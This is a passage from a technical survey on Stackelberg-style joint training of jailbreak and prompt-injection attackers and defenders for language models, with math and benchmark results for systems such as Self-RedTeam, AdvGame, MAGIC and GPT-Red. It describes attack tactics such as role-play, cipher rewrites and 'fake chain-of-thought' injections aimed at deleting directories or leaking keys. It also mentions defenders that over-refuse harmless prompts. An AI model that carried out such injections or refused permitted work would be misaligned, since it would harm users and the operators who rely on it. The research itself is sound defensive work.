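An ordinary defender uses the direct term, $\nabla_t L_D$. The correction multiplies the defender's sensitivity to the attack, $\nabla_a L_D$, by the attacker's response to a change in the defence. That response is smaller when the attacker's curvature, $\nabla^2_{aa} L_A$, is larger, meaning that the attacker's loss rises more sharply as it moves away from its best response. The response also depends on the cross-derivative, $\nabla^2_{at} L_A$, which measures how a change in the defence alters the attacker's gradient.

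### A defence that only discourages attacks

Suppose $t$ and $a$ are single numbers, the strength of the defence and the attacker's effort, with losses

$$L_A = \frac{a^2}{2} - a(1-t), \qquad L_D = \frac{t^2}{2} + a$$

A stronger defence reduces what the attacker gains from effort. But a given amount of attacker effort causes the defender the same loss however strong the defence is, perhaps because staff have to review every attempt.

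The attacker's best response is $a = 1 - t$. In the simultaneous game, the defender takes $a$ as given, so its gradient is $t$ and it chooses $t = 0$. The attacker then chooses $a = 1$, and the defender's loss is 1. When the defender leads, the curvature, the cross-derivative and the sensitivity to the attack are all 1, so its total gradient is $t - 1$. It chooses $t = 1$, the attacker makes no effort, and the defender's loss is 0.5.

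The table shows where each procedure settles if the attacker's learning rate is 0.5.

| Defender's training | Defence $t$ | Effort $a$ | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous or alternating steps | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Near-converged attacker | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Differentiating through 1 attacker step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Differentiating through 2 attacker steps | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.531 |
| Leader's total gradient | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

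Training the attacker to convergence does not help this defender, because the defender's direct gradient, $t$, does not depend on $a$. Updating the defender more slowly gives the attacker time to respond, but the defender becomes a leader only if its update also accounts for that response.

In other games, a defender who ignores the attacker's response never converges. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) tests its algorithms on a game in which, for each coordinate, the defender's loss is $7t + a^2$ and the attacker's is $3(a-t)^2$. The direct gradient is always 7, so this defender would keep lowering $t$ forever. A leader anticipates the attacker's best response, $a = t$, and so minimizes $7t + t^2$, stopping at $t = -3.5$.

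### When the correction vanishes

In a zero-sum game, $L_A = -L_D$, so the defender's sensitivity to the attack is

$$\nabla_a L_D = -\nabla_a L_A$$

This is zero once the attacker has converged, so the whole correction disappears. The result is a case of Danskin's theorem, by which the slope of a worst-case loss equals the slope with the worst attack held fixed. When the payoffs are opposed and the attacker is fully trained, a developer can therefore train a Stackelberg defender with ordinary gradients.

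Several attacks can tie for worst, as role-play and ciphers do against the defender that blocks them equally often. The worst-case loss can then have a kink instead of a single slope, so training has to include all the tied attacks.

The correction also vanishes in some general-sum games. Adding a loss that depends only on the defender's weights, such as a penalty for unhelpful answers to ordinary users, doesn't change $\nabla_a L_D$. But the correction is generally not zero if the attacker maximises the defender's loss minus a penalty $c(a)$ for its own effort. The attacker then stops when the penalty for a little more effort would equal the gain, so a little more effort would still hurt the defender. Training can impose such a penalty on the attacker for changing the meaning of a request or for moving too far from its reference model.

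Weak attackers make the correction matter even in a zero-sum game. Take the earlier example of a local minimax point, where the defender's loss is

$$f(t,a) = -t^2 + 5ta - a^2$$

A defender that leads should move towards $t = 0$. Suppose the attacker starts at $a = 0$ and takes one step with a learning rate of 0.05. It reaches only $a = 0.25t$, a tenth of its best response. The direct gradient is then $-2t + 5a = -0.75t$, which pushes the defender away from 0. Differentiating through the attacker's step adds $1.125t$, for a total of $0.375t$, which moves the defender towards 0. A developer could also fix the problem by training the attacker for longer.

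### Cycling and learning rates

Two learning players can cycle around the solution even when both use the right gradients. In the game above, simultaneous steps with a learning rate of 0.01 for both players make the cycle almost three times as large after 1,000 steps. Alternating steps shrink it by about 18%. Doubling the attacker's learning rate, with simultaneous steps, shrinks it to less than a thousandth of its original size. A leader who uses the total gradient against a converged attacker moves straight to the solution.

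*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) studies a leader who uses the total gradient while the follower takes ordinary gradient steps. The leader's learning rate shrinks faster than the follower's, with the ratio of the leader's rate to the follower's approaching zero, so that the follower can keep up.

Training provably converges to a local Stackelberg equilibrium in zero-sum games if it starts close enough to one and the losses are smooth enough. The guarantee is weaker in general-sum games, where training may settle at a stable point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium or keep cycling without converging.

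Their experiments included generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another classifies images as real or generated. The leader's update prevented the cycling that simultaneous steps can cause. Simultaneous training sometimes settled at points that were Stackelberg but not Nash equilibria, and the networks performed well there. A developer who trains with simultaneous steps may therefore end up with a Stackelberg defender unintentionally.

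### Unrolled training on language tasks

Differentiating through a series of the follower's updates is called unrolling. *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applied it to language models before jailbreaks became a common concern. Rather than writing text, the attacker made small changes to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, to change the model's output as much as possible. The main aim was to improve accuracy on ordinary text, with robustness as a secondary benefit.

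The training update accounted for the attacker's update rule by differentiating through its steps, a technique called unrolling, and one or two steps were enough. On the development set of GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, a BERT-base model averaged 84.5 with unrolling, 83.8 with SMART, an earlier method that treats the attacker as fixed, and 81.5 with ordinary training. Unrolling also outperformed SMART in English–Vietnamese translation, scoring 32.8 against 31.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and on the development set of Adversarial NLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions, scoring 49.3% against 47.8%.

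In this game the attacker tries to increase the same penalty that the defender tries to reduce, so by Danskin's theorem the correction would have vanished if the attacker had converged. Anticipation probably helped because the attacker was stopped after a step or two. Zuo and colleagues did this on purpose, since strong attacks can reduce accuracy on ordinary text. A jailbreak defender needs to withstand strong attacks, so these results are weak evidence about whether unrolling would help it.

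### Why jailbreak training is harder

A jailbreak attacker writes prompts in words, which can't change by the tiny amounts that calculus requires. A small change to a word's embedding usually produces a vector that matches no word, so no user could type it. Developers can instead differentiate with respect to the attacker's weights, because the probability of each prompt changes smoothly with them.

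They then have to estimate gradients from samples. In the training used by Bullwinkel and colleagues, each model produces a group of outputs, and the update makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If every output in a group earns the same reward, the group contributes no gradient. The cross-derivative is harder to estimate. If the attacker's reward is $r$, the cross-derivative of its average reward is

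$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r\;\nabla_a \log \pi_a(p)\;\nabla_t \log \pi_t(y \mid p)^\top\,\big]$$

where $p$ is the prompt and $y$ the reply. Each sample multiplies two noisy quantities, one for the attacker's choice of prompt and one for the defender's choice of reply. An attacker that rarely succeeds gives very few informative samples.

The attacker's size is also a problem, because the curvature matrix for an attacker with 7 billion weights would have about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Software can multiply this matrix by a vector without writing it out, using about as much computation as an ordinary gradient, but unrolling needs such a product for every attacker step.

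Naveiro and Ríos Insua compare two algorithms for calculating the derivative. The backward algorithm runs all the attacker's steps, stores the attacker's weights after each one, and then works back through them. Its running time stays manageable for large models, but storing 40 versions of a 7-billion-weight attacker at two bytes per weight would take 560 gigabytes. The forward algorithm updates the derivative along with the attacker, so it doesn't store earlier versions, but its running time is proportional to the number of attacker weights.

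More computing power would not necessarily solve the problem. Zuo and colleagues note that unrolling did not reliably improve generative adversarial networks, and they attribute this to noisy gradients from differentiating through a network with many weights. Their attacker changed only embeddings, which have far fewer dimensions than a network's weights. A jailbreak attacker that is itself a language model is closer to the generative adversarial network case. Large networks may also have many equally good weight settings, in which case the curvature matrix has no inverse.

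### Leader training for language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods avoid most of these calculations, although their followers are not jailbreak attackers. The simplest approach is to drop the correction and let the follower learn faster. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) trains a leader to write an answer and a follower to read it and write a better one. A preference model compares the two answers, and the game is zero-sum apart from a constant. In the main comparison, the follower's learning rate was five times the leader's, which worked better than equal rates or a ratio of ten. The leader's answers roughly tied with a Nash method's, winning 50.3% of comparisons.

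Their convergence guarantee covers the average of the policies over training, but not the final policy. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) prove that the final policies converge in a related zero-sum game with penalties for moving away from reference models. The proof requires a separate probability for every possible response and a follower that learns faster than the leader. If the leader's learning rate times its penalty strength is 0.01, the bound on the leader's distance from equilibrium halves about every 69 steps. Training was often unstable with real language models, so Formenti and colleagues started both players at the same learning rate and gradually increased the follower's relative to the leader's.

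Some methods with "Stackelberg" in their names do not use the leader's gradient. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) approximates its equilibrium with alternating updates. In *Learning to Re-Draft* (2026), a method for training text-diffusion models, the leader anticipates a single update by the follower.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) comes closest to using the leader's full gradient. The leader is a language model, and the follower is the reward model that scores its outputs. Developers periodically retrain the reward model on those outputs, so the language model influences its own future scores. Ordinary training leaves this influence out of the update. Gauthier and colleagues show that the missing correction acts like a bonus or penalty on each output, depending on how retraining on that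 output would change the scores. To make the correction practical to compute, they replace the inverse curvature matrix with the identity matrix, which removes the need for second derivatives.

The test used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 817 questions. Excluding ties, the corrected model won 63% of its comparisons with ordinary training. That version used a judge's preferences to calculate the reward model's errors, so part of the gain may have come from this extra information. A version that estimated the errors from successive copies of the reward model won 55%, with 374 ties. The follower was also very small, because only the last part of the reward model changed during training.

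A leader can also learn from experience how the follower responds. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), a leader and a follower, both language models, play repeated games. The follower updates its weights after every 20-round episode. The leader updates only after five episodes, using its total reward, which reflects the follower's learning. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, two ordinary learners averaged about 0 points per round, while the leader averaged 0.99 out of a possible 1.

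No leader could earn more than 0 on average against a best-responding opponent, so this one succeeded by exploiting its opponent's mistakes. A defender trained this way might learn to mislead its training attacker without becoming safer against others. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) instead trains a separate model of the follower's responses and trains the leader against it, so the leader's success depends on how accurate that model is.

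Sometimes the best response has a formula, and training needs no inner loop. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses one for a language model that responds to a chosen reward. The same formula gives a first-order correction for a jailbreak attacker with a penalty of strength $\tau$ for moving away from its reference model. Let $\ell(p,t)$ be the defender's average loss on prompt $p$ and $r(p,t)$ the attacker's average reward for it. If the attacker draws prompts from its best response, the total gradient is

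$$\frac{dL_D}{dt} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_t\,\ell(p,t)\big] + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell(p,t),\,\nabla_t\,r(p,t)\big)$$

The covariance measures how much a change in the defence shifts the attacker towards or away from prompts that cause the defender more loss. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to send a prompt that causes a loss of 10 and one that causes a loss of 2, and $\tau$ is 1. If strengthening the defence lowers the attacker's reward for the higher-loss prompt by 1 per unit and leaves the other reward unchanged, the covariance is −2. The attacker's change in prompts alone then lowers the defender's expected loss at a rate of 2 per unit. Estimating the covariance requires no second derivatives, only a good sample of the prompts that the best attacker would send.

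All of these corrections also depend on the attacker's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, study a leader who faces a no-regret learner, one whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. Earlier work had shown that a leader who knows the learner's payoffs can steer it to the Stackelberg outcome under mild conditions. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this if the leader doesn't know the payoffs, even if only two sets of payoffs are possible. In some cases, the leader can still steer the learner if it knows enough about how the learner updates. A developer knows a training attacker's payoffs and update rule because it wrote them, but it usually knows neither for the people who attack the released model.

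## What have joint attacker and defender training runs shown?

Several groups have trained a jailbreak attacker and a defender together, but none of the systems compared below uses the leader's gradient. Instead, each update treats the opponent as fixed. The three main systems are Self-RedTeam (Liu et al.), AdvGame (Paulus et al.), and MAGIC.

All three take plain harmful and harmless requests from the WildJailbreak dataset. The attacker rewrites a request without changing its intent, the defender answers the rewritten version, and a judge model grades the result. They differ in most other ways.

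| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One, in both roles | Two | Two |
| Updates | Both roles in the same step | Both models in the same step | 15 steps for each model in turn |
| Rewards | Mostly zero-sum | General-sum | Mostly zero-sum |
| Judge in training | WildGuard, labels | Qwen2.5 32B or Llama 3.3 70B, pairwise choices | Qwen3Guard, labels |
| Additional training | Ordinary conversation | None | Warm-up for the attacker |

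### Self-RedTeam

In each step, the model rewrites a batch of requests as the attacker and then answers them as the defender. It reasons before each output, but the opposing role doesn't see the reasoning. Besides the zero-sum rewards for harm and refusal, both roles earn points for correct formatting, and the attacker earns points for preserving the request's intent. Half of the requests go to the defender unchanged.

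The update applies the sum of the two roles' gradients to one set of weights, so training can stop at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. For example, if one role's gradient is +1 and the other's is −1, the sum is zero, although each role could still gain by changing alone. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also trains one model in both roles, with a parameter that sets how much the attack and defence rewards count.

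Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of Llama with its refusals removed. They report that training reduced attack success rates by up to 95%. Llama's rate on plain harmful requests fell by about that much, from 6.3% to 0.3%. Reductions were smaller on four sets of jailbreak prompts, ranging from 33% to 68% for the four models with intact safety training. The largest was for Llama on WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts, where the rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4%. Against PAIR, which adapts its prompts to the defender, the rate for Qwen 14B fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

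Joint training also produced more varied attacks. On a measure of how much the prompts differ in meaning, the jointly trained attacker scored 17.8% higher than one trained against a fixed defender. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks by tactic, 86.3% of those from the attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic, while no tactic exceeded 30% after joint training. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw similar narrowing in an attacker trained against a fixed GPT-4.1. That attacker almost always presented its request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

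The comparison with defender-only training is less clear. WildJailbreak's jailbreaks succeeded against Qwen 14B 27.2% of the time after joint training and 51.4% after defender-only training on a fixed set of prompts. But both methods made the model worse at conversation. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares its replies with a stronger model's, fell from 36.9% to between 21% and 23%.

Liu and colleagues therefore added training on ordinary conversations, using replies the model had written before safety training. This restored the AlpacaEval score to 38.1% but raised the jailbreak success rate to 37.2%. A defender-only run with the same addition had a jailbreak success rate of 50.5%. On Qwen 7B and Llama, the joint runs with this addition did slightly worse than the defender-only runs on two other sets of jailbreaks, DAN and HarmBench.

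General knowledge barely changed, but scores on IFEval, which checks whether replies follow explicit instructions such as length limits, fell by 6 to 9 percentage points on the four models tested.

### AdvGame

AdvGame's attacker writes two versions of each request, and the defender writes two replies to each version. A judge picks the better reply to each version, then picks the better version by comparing the two winning replies. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes each winning output more likely relative to the losing one.

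The prompts and replies used in training come from a running average of each model's recent weights, which changes more smoothly than the latest weights do. Each model therefore trains against an average of its opponent's recent versions.

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with the original models and with Self-RedTeam. The table shows attack success rates and Arena-Hard scores. Arena-Hard scores measure how well a model answers difficult user requests, so higher scores are better.

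| Model and test | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 7B, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 |
| Llama 8B, WildJailbreak | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Llama 8B, DAN | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame did better than Self-RedTeam on most tests, although Self-RedTeam's Llama defender resisted the DAN prompts better. PAIR succeeded 7.2% of the time against AdvGame's Qwen defender and 37.2% against Self-RedTeam's. GCG, which uses gradients to find unreadable strings, succeeded about equally often against both (25.3% and 23.4%). AdvGame's attacker writes only readable prompts, so its defender wasn't trained against such strings.

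In ablations, Paulus and colleagues changed one part of AdvGame at a time to find which parts mattered most for Qwen 7B. The figures are again attack success rates.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

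Training the attacker helped, but pairwise judging and averaged weights helped more. Another version of AdvGame replaced DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares scores within a group of outputs. This version is closer to Self-RedTeam because its judge also grades outputs separately, but it keeps separate models and general-sum rewards. Its attack success rate was 14.9% on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak. Separate models and general-sum rewards therefore can't explain most of the drop on HarmBench from 16.8% for Self-RedTeam to 4.7% for AdvGame with DPO. On WildJailbreak, the GRPO version achieved more than half of the improvement.

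With GRPO, averaging instead raised the HarmBench rate from 14.9% to 33.6%. The benefit of averaging therefore depends on the learning algorithm, and facing a slowly changing opponent does not always help.

### MAGIC

MAGIC first teaches its attacker to rewrite requests. The data for this warm-up include 8,800 harmful prompts in 20 styles, such as role-play, slang and Morse code, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reinforcement learning then alternates between training the defender for 15 steps against a frozen attacker and training the attacker for 15 steps against a frozen defender.

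This schedule is meant to approximate the subgame-perfect equilibrium in MAGIC's safety theorem, but is also a common way to seek a Nash equilibrium. MAGIC's defender trains only on prompts that the frozen attacker sends, so it gets no direct practice on the unsent prompts where the two kinds of equilibrium differ. MAGIC also sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model to zero, whereas AdvGame's penalty encourages its attacker to keep using a wider range of prompts.

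The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) distinguishes updates within a shared round from games with an explicit order of moves. In all three systems, the attacker writes before the defender replies, but only MAGIC updates the models in turn.

On Qwen 7B, MAGIC reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak's jailbreaks from 70.1% to 19.8%, while Self-RedTeam reduced it to 44.2%. The model trained with MAGIC still answered 96.8% of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. The gains were smaller against attackers that adapt, such as PAIR, whose success rate fell from 44.4% to 25.3% with MAGIC and to 31.9% with Self-RedTeam.

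X-Teaming tested each defender on 158 harmful tasks, using ten attack strategies per task. At least one strategy succeeded on 94.9% of tasks against the original model, 89.9% against Self-RedTeam and 85.4% against MAGIC. The success rates for individual strategies were 50.7%, 50.4% and 43.0%, in the same order.

In MAGIC's ablations, the full system was not the most resistant to attack. The table gives percentages for Qwen 7B.

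| Version | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless lookalikes answered | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 2.4 | 49.6 | 34.5 |
| Attacker frozen after warm-up | 12.7 | 91.6 | 23.5 |
| Attacker trained without warm-up | 8.0 | 87.6 | 28.2 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 33.2 |

The version trained without an attacker blocked almost every jailbreak but also refused half of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. A capable attacker supplies more convincing harmless prompts of this kind during training, so the defender cannot do well by refusing everything that seems suspicious. This is evidence that joint training improves the balance between safety and over-refusal, but not that it makes jailbreaks less likely to succeed.

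Some figures in *MAGIC* are inconsistent. For the version without an attacker, the jailbreak success rate is 2.4% in the full results but 12.7% in a summary table. For the full system on Llama, the rate is 14.7% in the main comparison but 28.1% in the ablations. Self-RedTeam's 21.4% falls between those last two values, so which system did better on this test depends on which figure is right.

### Does it help to train the attacker?

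Training the attacker lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak's jailbreaks from 16.6% to 8.5% in AdvGame, but raised it from 12.7% to 19.8% in MAGIC. One possible reason is that, before this training, AdvGame's attacker had learned only the output format, while MAGIC's had already practised 20 styles of rewriting. Self-RedTeam's defender-only run had no attacker, so comparing it with joint training doesn't separate the benefit of facing rewritten prompts from the effect of the attacker continuing to learn.

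The attacker's strength also matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the same Qwen 7B defender against attackers with 7 and 14 billion parameters. With the larger attacker, jailbreak success on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%, but the share of harmless prompts resembling jailbreaks that the defender answered also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%. They ran each setting only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

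### Why the systems are hard to rank

Even the original Qwen 7B model gets very different scores from different research groups. The table shows attack success rates on WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts.

| Source | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Source's own later system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4 | 48.9 | – |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| *MAGIC* | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 |
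| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 85.9 | 41.1 | 31.7 or 21.2 |

Differences between the judges probably explain much of this variation. Liu and colleagues used WildGuard for this test, Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o instructed to look for harm rather than a missing refusal, and MAGIC used Qwen3Guard. Bullwinkel and colleagues took their Self-RedTeam figure from Paulus and colleagues but measured the original model themselves, so that row mixes two evaluations.

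The choice of judge can also affect how effective training appears. On HarmBench's plain harmful requests, MAGIC reduced the attack success rate from 25.0% to 1.9% with Qwen3Guard as the judge, but from 25.6% to 13.4% with GPT-4o. Qwen3Guard had also supplied MAGIC's training rewards, so the defender may have learned to satisfy that judge. This can't be the whole explanation, because Self-RedTeam was trained with WildGuard and shows a similar gap, with a success rate of 4.7% under Qwen3Guard and 19.4% under GPT-4o.

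The systems also differed in how much computing they used for training, which could account for some of AdvGame's advantage. Liu and colleagues trained on four H200 GPUs for two to four hours, or 8 to 16 GPU-hours. Paulus and colleagues allowed each AdvGame run up to 48 hours on 16 H200s, or 768 GPU-hours, although a run could stop earlier, after 1,000 steps.

Because of these differences, we cannot attribute a system's results to the game its designers chose. MAGIC's researchers argue that a model with shared weights receives conflicting gradients from its roles as attacker and defender, but they did not test a shared-weight version of MAGIC. Paulus and colleagues argue that joint updates avoid the inefficiency and instability of alternating ones, but none of their ablations uses alternating updates.

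### Has anyone changed only the order of play?

No ablation of Self-RedTeam, AdvGame or MAGIC isolates the effect of the order of play or of how far the attacker adapts before the defender's next update. Freezing the attacker comes closest, but it stops the attacker from learning at all.

Paulus and colleagues tested a limited form of anticipation. AdvGame normally judges an attacker's prompt by the better of the defender's two replies, so the attacker learns to anticipate a slightly improved defender. Training with this anticipation produced a slightly better defender than training without it. However, a Stackelberg defender would have to anticipate the attacker, rather than the reverse.

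In an ablation, Bullwinkel and colleagues changed only how often their system switches between updating the attacker and the defender, from every ten steps to every step. They ran each version for 300 steps with three random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of attack success rates across seeds.

| Test | Switch every 10 steps | Switch every step |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 6.0 ± 1.8 |
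| WildJailbreak | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 6.6 |
| DAN | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
| WildGuardTest | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |

Longer turns look slightly better on three of the four tests, but every difference is within one standard deviation. With so few seeds, the standard error of the WildJailbreak difference is about 5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. In both versions, the two players also alternate turns of equal length, so neither becomes the slower player who leads.

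The evidence on joint updates comes from different systems. When Paulus and colleagues updated both models together using GRPO, the rewards fluctuated widely. Bullwinkel and colleagues alternated GRPO updates and found training stable, even when they switched models after every step. But they gave the attacker a head start and normalised each reward separately in most runs, so alternation may not explain the stability. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains a defender that carries out tasks as an agent, uses GRPO and calculates both players' updates from the same interactions. It gives more weight to tasks on which the defender's results vary, since these offer more to learn from.

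A direct test of the two models would keep the starting models, rewards, judge, data and computing budget the same. One group of runs would vary the number of attacker updates before each defender update. Another would add the leader's correction to the defender's gradient. Researchers could then train new attackers separately against each finished defender to measure whether either change helped.

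## Why can a trained defender end up fitted to an outdated attacker?

When joint training ends with an update to the defender, the finished defender has trained only against outdated attackers, which learned from its earlier versions. The defender is a follower in that last update because it responds to existing attacks, but it becomes a leader at release because new attackers can study the finished model and respond to it.

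### The last round of an alternating loop

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, described an early loop of this kind, built at Meta. They started the attacker and the defender from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model and gave the attacker about 1,700 hand-written malicious prompts to imitate. Each round then had four steps:

1. The attacker writes new prompts that resemble its successes from the previous round.
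2. The current defender answers them, and two reward models score the answers for safety and helpfulness.
3. The attacker trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers.
4. The defender trains on those of its own answers that scored well on both measures.

Suppose the loop stops with version 4 of the defender. That version trained on prompts that the attacker had tried on version 3, and the attacker had learned to write them from its successes against version 2. The last round also produces a newer attacker, but version 4 does not train on its prompts.

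The defender also learns little from the attacks that beat it. In most rounds, Ge and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt, so a successful attack produced an unsafe answer and no training example for the defender. In the last round, they sampled several, which gave the defender a chance to learn from a safe one.

The table shows the percentage of answers that the safety reward model judged unsafe.

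| Prompts | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

Between rounds 1 and 2, the attacker's new prompts became slightly more successful, even though the defender was improving on the fixed set of prompts. In round 4, the new prompts succeeded about twice as often as the fixed ones. Ge and colleagues stopped after that round because the loop no longer produced enough training data, and they suggested further progress would need outside help, such as human red-teamers. A loop can therefore run out of successful attacks while other attackers could still find some.

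### A loop that never settles

In the game with two attack families, the last update can leave the defender blocking an attack that the attacker no longer uses. The defender can block either role-play or ciphers, and the attacker can use only one of them. Suppose the two sides take turns choosing the best response to the other's latest choice. The attacker uses role-play, the defender blocks it, the attacker switches to ciphers, the defender blocks those instead, and the cycle starts again.

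After every defender update, the training attacker succeeds 0% of the time. A developer who stops there sees a perfect score, but the defender blocks only the attack family it was just trained against. A new attacker uses the other family and always succeeds. More rounds of training don't help, because every defender in the cycle leaves one family unblocked.

If the developer trains on both families equally and the defender divides its protection evenly, a fresh attacker succeeds only half the time, as in the game's equilibrium. But training on an equal mix doesn't guarantee an even division, because a defender that blocks only role-play stops as many training attacks as one that blocks each family half the time. Something else has to favor the even division, such as a penalty for moving away from a reference model that treats both families alike.

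Real models don't switch so completely between rounds, but experiments show a similar gap between fixed and adapting attackers. In one run of *CoDeL* (2026), a method for defending agents against prompt injection, the attacks never changed, and their success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually reached zero. In another run, the defender stayed fixed while the attacker adapted, and the success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. The 27.3% starting rate suggests this defender was early in training, so the run doesn't measure how well a fully trained defender would perform.

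### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI's GPT-Red, published in July 2026, addresses part of the problem by letting the attacker query the defender before submitting an attack. Most of its tasks are prompt injections, either indirect (planted in something the defender reads) or direct (a user's message that tries to override the developer's instructions).

GPT-Red can test drafts of each attack on the defender and revise them based on what the defender did, often with token probabilities and a judge's comments as well. Wallace and colleagues found that with a frozen attacker, successive revisions succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts, especially when the attacker could make many queries.

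Training repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a task and a defender from a population of models.
2. Choose where the attacker may insert text and what it should achieve, such as deleting a directory or sending a secret key to a website.
3. Let the attacker query the defender and submit a final attack. Discard the drafts.
4. Check that the attack obeys the rules of the task. An invalid attack earns nothing.
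5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its work.
6. Reward the attacker if the attack succeeds, and the defender if it resists the attack and completes its task.
7. Update both models with reinforcement learning.

The attacker in step 3 responds to a defender it has just observed, much like a Stackelberg follower. But the defender's update is not a Stackelberg leader's gradient, because it contains no term for how the attacker's weights will change in response.

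Wallace and colleagues tested whether the attacker needs training. In a smaller experiment, they trained defenders against a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could query the defender, and a self-play attacker that trained alongside the defender it attacked. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust to held-out direct injections, so letting a frozen attacker query the defender was not as effective as training the attacker.

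The results were similar on the GPT-5.1 scenarios in which GPT-Red far outperformed human red-teamers. GPT-5.5, without special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it could not query the target. It did much better when it could, but GPT-Red still beat it. On ten other tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red progressed at a similar rate on the easy ones, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

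### Old attackers, new attackers and many defenders

A cycling attacker would forget how to beat earlier defenders. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues saved versions of both models during training and tested attackers against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers almost always did better against every version of the defender, and early attackers did poorly against all of them. In the two-family cycle, by contrast, a later attacker does no better on average, because its success depends only on which family the defender blocks.

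This is good evidence that the attacker was accumulating skills. But if the trend continued after training stopped, the next attacker would beat the final defender more often than the last attacker did.

Training only the attacker gave worse results. Those attackers did well against the defender they had trained on but worse against others, and they were more likely to settle on one style of attack. Liu and colleagues also found that attackers settled on one style when the defender was fixed. The same often happened in early self-play runs with a single defender, so Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses.

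In one run, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen defenders. Attacks that worked on one defender often failed on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. Testing a new defender only on stored attacks can therefore underestimate the attacker, because the defender may resist every stored prompt and still have a weakness that the attacker would find with a few queries.

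### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5's weights and trained it against past models up to and including GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red finished training before it generated injections for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from an attacker that had never trained against it.

GPT-5.6 became much more robust to attacks that developers already knew about. For example, an early version of GPT-Red discovered "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's plan as its own. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from a 2025 competition.

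Some stored attacks were harder to resist. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on whole datasets and one whole area, coding agents, that they had left out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the test, although grading errors may account for some of the failures.

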